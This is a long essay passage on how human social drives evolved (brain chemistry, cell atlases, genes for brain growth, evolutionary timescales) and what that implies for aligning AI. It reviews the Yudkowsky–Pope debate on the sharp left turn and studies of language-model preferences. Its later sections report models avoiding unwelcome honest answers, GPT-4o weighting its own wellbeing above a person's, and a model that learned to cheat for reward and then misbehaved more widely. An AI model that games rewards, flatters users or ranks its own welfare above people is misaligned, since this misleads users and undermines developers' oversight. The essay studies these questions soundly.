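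Another difference in dopamine lies in the cortex. In 2017, André Sousa, Nenad Sestan and their colleagues compared gene activity in 16 brain regions from six humans, five chimpanzees and five macaques. They found that some *interneurons*, cells that connect nearby neurons, appear to make dopamine in the human cortex, and that chimpanzees and gorillas lack these dopamine-making cells there. *Our evolved unique pleasure circuit makes humans different from apes* takes this as evidence that humans have a special system for pleasure. That goes well beyond the finding, because dopamine in the cortex also affects memory and attention, and nobody has shown that these cells produce pleasure.

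The hormones oxytocin and vasopressin are more obvious candidates for a change in social drives, given what they do in voles. In 2018, Christina Rogers and colleagues stained brain tissue for the fibres that carry them. In humans and chimpanzees, but not in macaques, they found oxytocin fibres in parts of the frontal cortex and vasopressin fibres in the insula, a region involved in sensing the body's state. Comparing only humans and macaques would have made these fibres look unique to humans. Since chimpanzees have them too, the fibres can't by themselves explain why humans treat strangers differently than chimpanzees do. Differences in the number of fibres or in the receptors that respond to the hormones might still matter, but a map of either shows only where a hormone can act, and the same hormone can make an animal friendlier or more aggressive depending on the circuit.

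### No map of an ape's drives

The best way to find altered drives would be to compare the cells of the hypothalamus and brainstem in humans and chimpanzees. Researchers can now do this with *cell atlases*, which sort hundreds of thousands of cells into types by which genes are active in each cell.

Recent atlases catalogue cells in the human and macaque hypothalamus. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (2025) sorts 433,369 human cells into 452 types and finds that most types of neuron have close counterparts in mice. *From identity to function*, a review of the brain's feeding circuits, describes a macaque atlas of 465,632 cells from eight males.

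Johansen, Fu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 1.8 million cell nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets in *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*. The basal ganglia are a group of brain regions that includes the striatum, and the atlas also covers the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons. The researchers identified 61 groups of cells that all three species share, and matched most of them to cells in mice.

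None of these atlases includes chimpanzees or any other nonhuman ape. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) describes the network that produced the basal ganglia atlas and is mapping the brains of humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. No comparable atlas seems to exist for the hypothalamus or brainstem of any nonhuman ape.

The gap will be hard to fill. *Brain Spatial Genomics Atlases* notes that ethical concerns make even macaque samples difficult to get. Rules on chimpanzee research are stricter still, and Bryant and colleagues had to use scans made before the United States tightened its regulations in 2015. Researchers can use tissue from apes that die of natural causes in zoos and sanctuaries, but they must preserve it quickly, and the apes are often old or ill.

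The atlases do show that evolution can change drives while keeping the same types of cell. Johansen and colleagues found that in every group of cells, thousands of genes were at least twice as active in one primate species as in another. One of the best-known opioid receptor genes marks particular compartments of the striatum in rodents but not in primates. In the human hypothalamus, some of the cells that control appetite differ from those of mice, as do the levels of receptors that current obesity drugs target. People and mice therefore use mostly the same types of cell to produce hunger, but their hunger circuits work differently. Social drives could differ between humans and chimpanzees in the same way, but nobody has yet been able to check.

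### Genes for a bigger brain

Geneticists have had more success finding changes that make the brain grow. Yoo and colleagues list several genes found only in humans that researchers link to the evolution of the frontal cortex. The two best known affect how many neurons a fetus makes.

*ARHGAP11B* began as a partial copy of an older gene, *ARHGAP11A*. A one-letter change in the copy's DNA later gave its protein a new ending. The protein makes certain *progenitors*, the cells that divide to produce neurons, multiply more. When researchers put the gene into marmoset fetuses, the normally almost smooth cortex grew larger and began to fold. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved. Adult mice with the gene had a larger cortex and more flexible memories.

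The *NOTCH2NL* genes are a small family that arose from partial copies of *NOTCH2*. They strengthen a signal that keeps progenitor cells dividing instead of turning into neurons. This delays the first neurons but produces more in the end. Each round of division doubles the number of progenitors, so a single extra round could give humans twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. Another human gene, *SRGAP2C*, makes connections between neurons mature more slowly in mice, which might help explain why people keep learning for so long.

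Other changes affect when and where the body uses a gene that both species have. For example, *HARE5* is a stretch of DNA that helps switch on the gene *FZD8* in the growing brain. In 2015, Lomax Boyd, Debra Silver and their colleagues compared mouse embryos carrying the human version of *HARE5* with embryos carrying the chimpanzee version. The human version became active earlier and more strongly, and the mice that had it grew brains about 12% larger.

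These discoveries strongly suggest that evolution enlarged the human learner, but they don't show that it left the drives alone, because growth is much easier to study. Scientists can grow *organoids*, small lumps of brain tissue, from human and chimpanzee stem cells, add or remove a gene, and count the neurons. Organoids have no social behavior, so they can't show whether a gene makes friendship more rewarding. Even in living mice, a 12% increase in brain size is easier to measure than a 12% increase in how much the animals enjoy company.

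This could badly distort the list of known changes. Suppose that half of the important changes affected growth and half affected drives, and that researchers had found a fifth of the growth changes but only a hundredth of the drive changes (these numbers are invented). About 95% of the known changes would then affect growth. *BAZ1B*, the gene that may have affected both human faces and friendliness, is one of the few candidates for a change in drives, and the evidence that it affects temperament is weak.

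Better genomes will help a little. Yoo and colleagues sequenced repetitive regions that earlier projects had left out, where copied genes such as *NOTCH2NL* tend to be. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* (2026) lines up 20 complete genomes, eight of them human. Several human genomes are useful because a DNA letter that differs between one person and one chimpanzee may also differ between two people, in which case it can't explain a difference between the species. But after researchers find a stretch of DNA that changed quickly in our ancestors, they still have to work out what it does, and they have few ways to tell whether it affects drives.

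### Whether there was enough time

Evolution had about 200,000 to 250,000 generations to build new motives in humans after the split from chimpanzees, though people who doubt that humans have such motives sometimes argue that there wasn't enough time. That range assumes that the split happened 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago and that each generation lasted 25 to 28 years. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts the split at about seven million years ago, which would allow 250,000 to 280,000 generations.

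The number of genetic changes in that time is large. According to *MUMmer4*, a paper on comparing genomes, the original chimpanzee genome project found that 1.23% of the letters it could line up differed from the human ones. A newer comparison gives 1.93%, partly because it covers more of the genome and probably counts more small insertions and deletions. The number of differences is then

0.0123 × 2.4 billion ≈ 30 million

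by the older method, and

0.0193 × 2.78 billion ≈ 54 million

by the newer one. About half of these changes probably happened on the human side, so our ancestors acquired something like 15 to 27 million. This leaves out larger rearrangements. Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5 to 27.3% of an ape genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another's at all, although much of that is repetitive DNA and some of it reflects the limits of the method.

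Most of these changes do nothing. But if only one in 10,000 affected the brain, that would still be 1,500 to 2,700 changes, plenty for both a larger cortex and some altered drives.

Helpful changes can also spread quickly. In a simple model, the time that a new variant takes to spread through a population of N breeding individuals is about

t = (2 / s) × ln(2N)

generations, where s is the advantage it gives. If N is 10,000 and people with one copy of the variant leave 1% more children, then t is about 2,000 generations, or roughly 50,000 years. More than a hundred such changes could have spread one after another since the split, and many more could have spread at the same time.

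The harder question is how long evolution has to wait for the right mutation. A given letter of DNA mutates in about 1.2 births per 100 million for each copy of the genome. With 20,000 copies in the population, a particular change to that letter or something equivalent appears about once every 4,200 generations. Most new variants die out by chance even when they are useful, and one with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading. The average wait therefore depends heavily on how many different mutations would do the job:

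| Mutations that would work | Average wait for one that goes on to spread |
|---|---|
| One particular mutation | About 208,000 generations |
| Any of 10 | About 21,000 generations |
| Any of 100 | About 2,100 generations |
| Two particular mutations, each useless without the other | Tens of millions of generations |

Retuning an old drive is like the third row, because many different mutations could make a friendly face slightly more rewarding, for example by adding receptors, strengthening a connection or slowing the breakdown of a chemical. Often no new mutation is needed, because people already vary in these traits and selection can act on the differences, as it did in Belyaev's foxes. If humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in the strength of shared drives, lack of time is not an objection to the idea that those differences evolved.

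Evolution rarely has to produce several new parts that are useless alone. A circuit that needed a new detector, a new pathway and a new link to reward all together could be more like the last row, and a few million years would be far too short. But a gene can start as a copy of another, as *ARHGAP11B* did, and a circuit can start as an old one that responds to something extra. A mother's response to her own baby's cry might first extend to her sister's baby, then to any baby in the group. Each step could be useful by itself and need only a small change.

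*A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution* finds that chimpanzees and bonobos differ in about 0.42% of their DNA letters outside the sex chromosomes, roughly a third of the older figure for humans and chimpanzees. Bonobos and chimpanzees separated only about 2.5 million years ago. If bonobos' friendliness to strangers is at least partly innate, this rough comparison suggests that an ape's response to outsiders can change in much less time and with far fewer mutations than separate humans from chimpanzees.

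The time argument therefore works only against an elaborate new circuit that had to appear all at once. It doesn't favour the larger learner over retuned drives, since both could come from small changes to systems our ancestors already had. Information inaccessibility, the claim that genes can't locate learned concepts in the brain, is a separate objection, and more time wouldn't remove it.

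## What each answer would mean for training AI systems

Developers build an AI system's learner, choose its rewards and supply its environment through data and tasks. If people care about strangers because of particular innate drives, an AI system with no counterpart to those drives may never come to care, however much it learns about people. But if this concern grows from simple rewards in a large learner surrounded by people, a large model that learns from human examples might acquire it too.

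Steven Byrnes takes the pessimistic view. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he responds to researchers who expect future AI to learn mainly from reward and think they know roughly how to make it care about people. Byrnes shares their expectation but strongly disagrees that making AI care about people is straightforward. In a comment on the essay, he points out that the brain's reward function includes social instincts. Developers would need a substitute for those instincts.

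Quintin Pope is more hopeful because he thinks people acquire their values from simple rewards by a process much like AI training. The two sides also disagree about whether human evolution is a warning.

### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training a system to do something doesn't make it want to do that thing. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever increased *reproductive fitness*, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including through relatives. Selection by this simple and exact standard still produced people who use birth control.

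*A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the objection that many people love having children. People compete for promotions and university places far more than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. The page also describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness. According to the page, many parents would probably be delighted, even though their children would no longer carry any of their genes.

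Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI could care about kindness only in the way that people care about their genes. It would then pursue something that used to go along with kindness but that people would find pointless.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* distinguishes two claims. The first, that people regularly give up fitness for other things they want, is hard to deny. The second is that the future would not be very good if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. This claim is more controversial, and human evolution supports it only if AI training is similar enough to evolution.

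### Learning instead of evolution

Pope replied in 2022 that human learning is a much better guide to AI than evolution is. Evolution never shaped anyone's values directly. It shaped the reward function and the learner, which then formed each person's values in a particular environment. Pope says these three things *screen off* evolution, which means that

P(values | reward function, learner, environment, evolution) = P(values | reward function, learner, environment)

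If we already knew everything about a girl's drives, brain and upbringing, we would learn nothing more about what she wants by studying how her drives evolved.

Pope adds that humans evolved only once, while billions of people have learned values during their lives, through a process researchers can still study. What people come to value usually has a lot to do with what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs and then became immensely powerful would be unlikely to get rid of all dogs.

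Pope also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people value fitness. None of our distant ancestors had the concept, so they could not differ in how much they valued it, and selection had no variation to act on. Alex Turner made a similar point to him about credit assignment, which can strengthen only thoughts that a person has. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* had already pointed out that people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. An AI system, by contrast, can encounter the concept of human welfare early in its training.

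A reader objected that people also value doing what is right, and that even philosophers disagree about what that means. An AI might easily form a concept of goodness, but the wrong one.

In 2022, Pope gave about 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to evidence from evolution and 36% to other sources, including economics and experiments on AI. He said he hadn't thought very deeply about these numbers. He later said he had shifted his weights a lot towards experiments on AI.

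Pope is right that once we know the three inputs, knowing about evolution adds nothing, but one of those inputs is the reward function. If evolution gave everyone an elaborate drive to care about others, then the billions of people he counts all learned their values with that drive. We could learn little from them about a learner without it, just as we can learn little from heritability about a drive that everyone shares. Human learning is therefore reassuring about AI only if human drives are simple, or if developers can make up for whatever drives an AI lacks.

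### Humanity's rapid rise

Soares expects AI to go through a *sharp left turn*, in which its abilities suddenly improve across many areas and its alignment fails to keep up. Supporters of this idea often cite humans, who went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny part of evolutionary time.

Pope attributes this leap to culture, which let people pass on learning that had previously died with each generation. He argues that AI training has no comparable waste, because developers put most of their computing power into one large model. To copy evolution, they would have to give each learner billions of times more optimisation than the process that designed it, then delete it and start again. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which gives other companies no reason to expect their cars to explode. He still thinks AI could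 improve very quickly, by contributing to AI research or collecting its own training data.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, replied that these two routes look a lot like culture, since people also work out better ways to teach one another and create teaching material for their children. He argues that we would surely find it reassuring if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout, so what really happened should worry us at least a little.

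Pope answered with the mathematics of evidence. Suppose that some general cause produces sudden leaps in all systems of this kind, including AI. Seeing the human leap should change the odds that such a cause exists as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(leap | general cause) / P(leap | no general cause)

Suppose the odds in favor of a general cause start at 1 to 4, and that such a cause would make the leap certain (these numbers are invented). If the leap had only a 5% chance of happening without one, the odds become 5 to 1. If culture alone had a 50% chance of producing the leap, they become 1 to 2. Pope thinks culture made the leap nearly certain anyway, in which case the odds hardly change.

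Pope and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how fully culture explains the human leap. Pope's explanation is good, but he would have to be certain of it to treat the leap as no evidence at all. It seems fairer to call the leap weak evidence.

Mowshowitz's best point is that if each person is a new learner in new surroundings, as Pope says, then values depend heavily on the details of training. Developers keep changing those details as they build more capable systems. This is a problem for anyone who finds the cultural explanation of human values comforting, because an AI that can easily learn kindness from its surroundings may also easily learn other values from them.

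### Whether evolution failed

Jacob Cannell denies that evolution failed. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by how many copies of a species' genes exist, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape. If intelligent animals tended to lose interest in reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs that died out. He adds that some people consciously try to continue their family line, and that selection would make them more common if other motives for having children failed.

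Several readers objected that selection doesn't favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common *relative to* other genes. Imagine a gene whose carriers have 5% more young than other animals, but which also reduces everyone's number of young by the same proportion. If p is the share of animals that carry it and k is the fraction of young that remain after this harm, then in the next generation the share is

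1.05pk / (1.05pk + (1 − p)k)

The k cancels out, so the gene spreads even if it drives the species to extinction. On this view, no matter how many people there are, evolution failed to produce people who want what it selects for.

Cannell replied that his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure. People who cite evolution as a warning about AI fear human extinction, and the equivalent disaster in evolution would be a species whose intelligence led to its own extinction. Humans haven't been a failure by any measure he considers reasonable.

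Cannell is judging the outcome and his critics are judging the motives, so they are partly talking about different things and could both be right. A species can do very well with motives that match fitness only loosely, as long as acting on them usually leads to children. But for most of human history, people had fewer ways than they do now to get what they wanted without having children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect motives and fitness to diverge further as technology improves, so past success is limited evidence about what happens next.

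Selection can also correct failures, because other groups gradually replace those that have few children. Developers can likewise correct an AI that goes wrong, but only while they still control it.

### What language models prefer

AI systems provide more direct evidence than evolution, because researchers can compare learners of different sizes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then tested whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking of 500 outcomes.

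The choices of more capable models fitted much better. One sign of inconsistent preferences is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. More capable models also had preferences more like one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train large models on much the same text.

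A larger learner may have more consistent preferences without having the ones people hoped for. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, implicitly gave one Japanese life about as much weight as ten American lives, and gave its own wellbeing more weight than that of a middle-class American.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that preferences become more coherent with scale. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. If it has coherent preferences, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models passed this test in only 59.5% of cases, and the largest version of GPT-5.4 did worse than the middle one:

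| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three versions did better when given time to reason. But, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, developers often train small models to imitate large ones, so comparing the versions doesn't isolate the effect of size.

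The test also counts a single small dip as a failure, which is very strict given that the choices mostly moved in the right direction. Yet a model that ignores the differences between versions can pass, because its choices never get worse. This leniency may have helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score even though its choices changed little from one version to the next.

The models in these experiments only said what they preferred, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. They also tended to avoid long versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more than long versions of creative ones. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. By the usual formula for such scores,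 a model would pick an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time.

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences *emergent* because the goals of training don't easily explain them. A preference for avoiding tedious work is one example, since developers often reward models for doing such work. But people complain a lot about tedious work, and models learn from what people write, so a model could have picked up the preference from text without having anything like boredom.

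Choosing something is also different from working for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models rank outcomes and found the rankings consistent. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition. If a text won, a sponsor would supposedly pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

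Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcomes were attached to them. They preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman urged a model to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting text to an ordinary attempt 76.8% of the time. Attaching a harmful outcome made the texts worse.

The models may have treated the sponsor as make-believe, but they responded to other parts of the same invented competition. The girl who wants the boy's company will run to the door for it, and a chimpanzee that wants a grape will work for one. The models consistently picked one outcome over another but didn't write any better to get it. Their preferences may therefore be less like human wants than their orderly rankings suggest.

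Few of these experiments changed what the models learned from. In one that did, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. It became less politically biased, including in situations it hadn't met during training. Rewards can affect much more than the behaviour that earns them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat for reward during training also began to misbehave in other ways.

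### Human text and chosen rewards

Language models are poor evidence about human evolution. Unlike a child, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing before it gets any reward for being helpful. Much of that writing praises kindness and condemns cruelty, and the people who wrote it had human drives. A kind language model therefore doesn't show that kindness can develop without special drives, because those drives may have helped produce the text it learned from.

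Which answer is right may not matter to developers. If a model can learn kindness from what people wrote, developers don't need to know how the hypothalamus makes people care. They also have an advantage over evolution, because people can read a model's answer and reward it if they judge it kind, whereas genes can't locate a learned concept such as a stranger in need.

*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, another essay by Pope, advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions. A reader pointed out that this assumes developers want a well-behaved AI. It also assumes that they can recognise a bad action. If people give higher ratings to answers they like, a model may learn to please them. This could be one reason the models Wang and colleagues tested avoided unwelcome truths. In terms of Byrnes's theory, ratings may give a model a rough equivalent of the human reward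 for approval, but no reward for other people's welfare.

The advantage of human text could also shrink. Byrnes expects future systems to depend less on imitating people and more on learning for themselves. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that their rewards will come from computer code, which can't simply refer to kindness as a sentence can. In the earlier sharing example, the far-sighted learner stopped giving away its food once it learned that it would get nothing back. An AI that picked up kindness from text could likewise lose it after years of learning from rewards unrelated to kindness.
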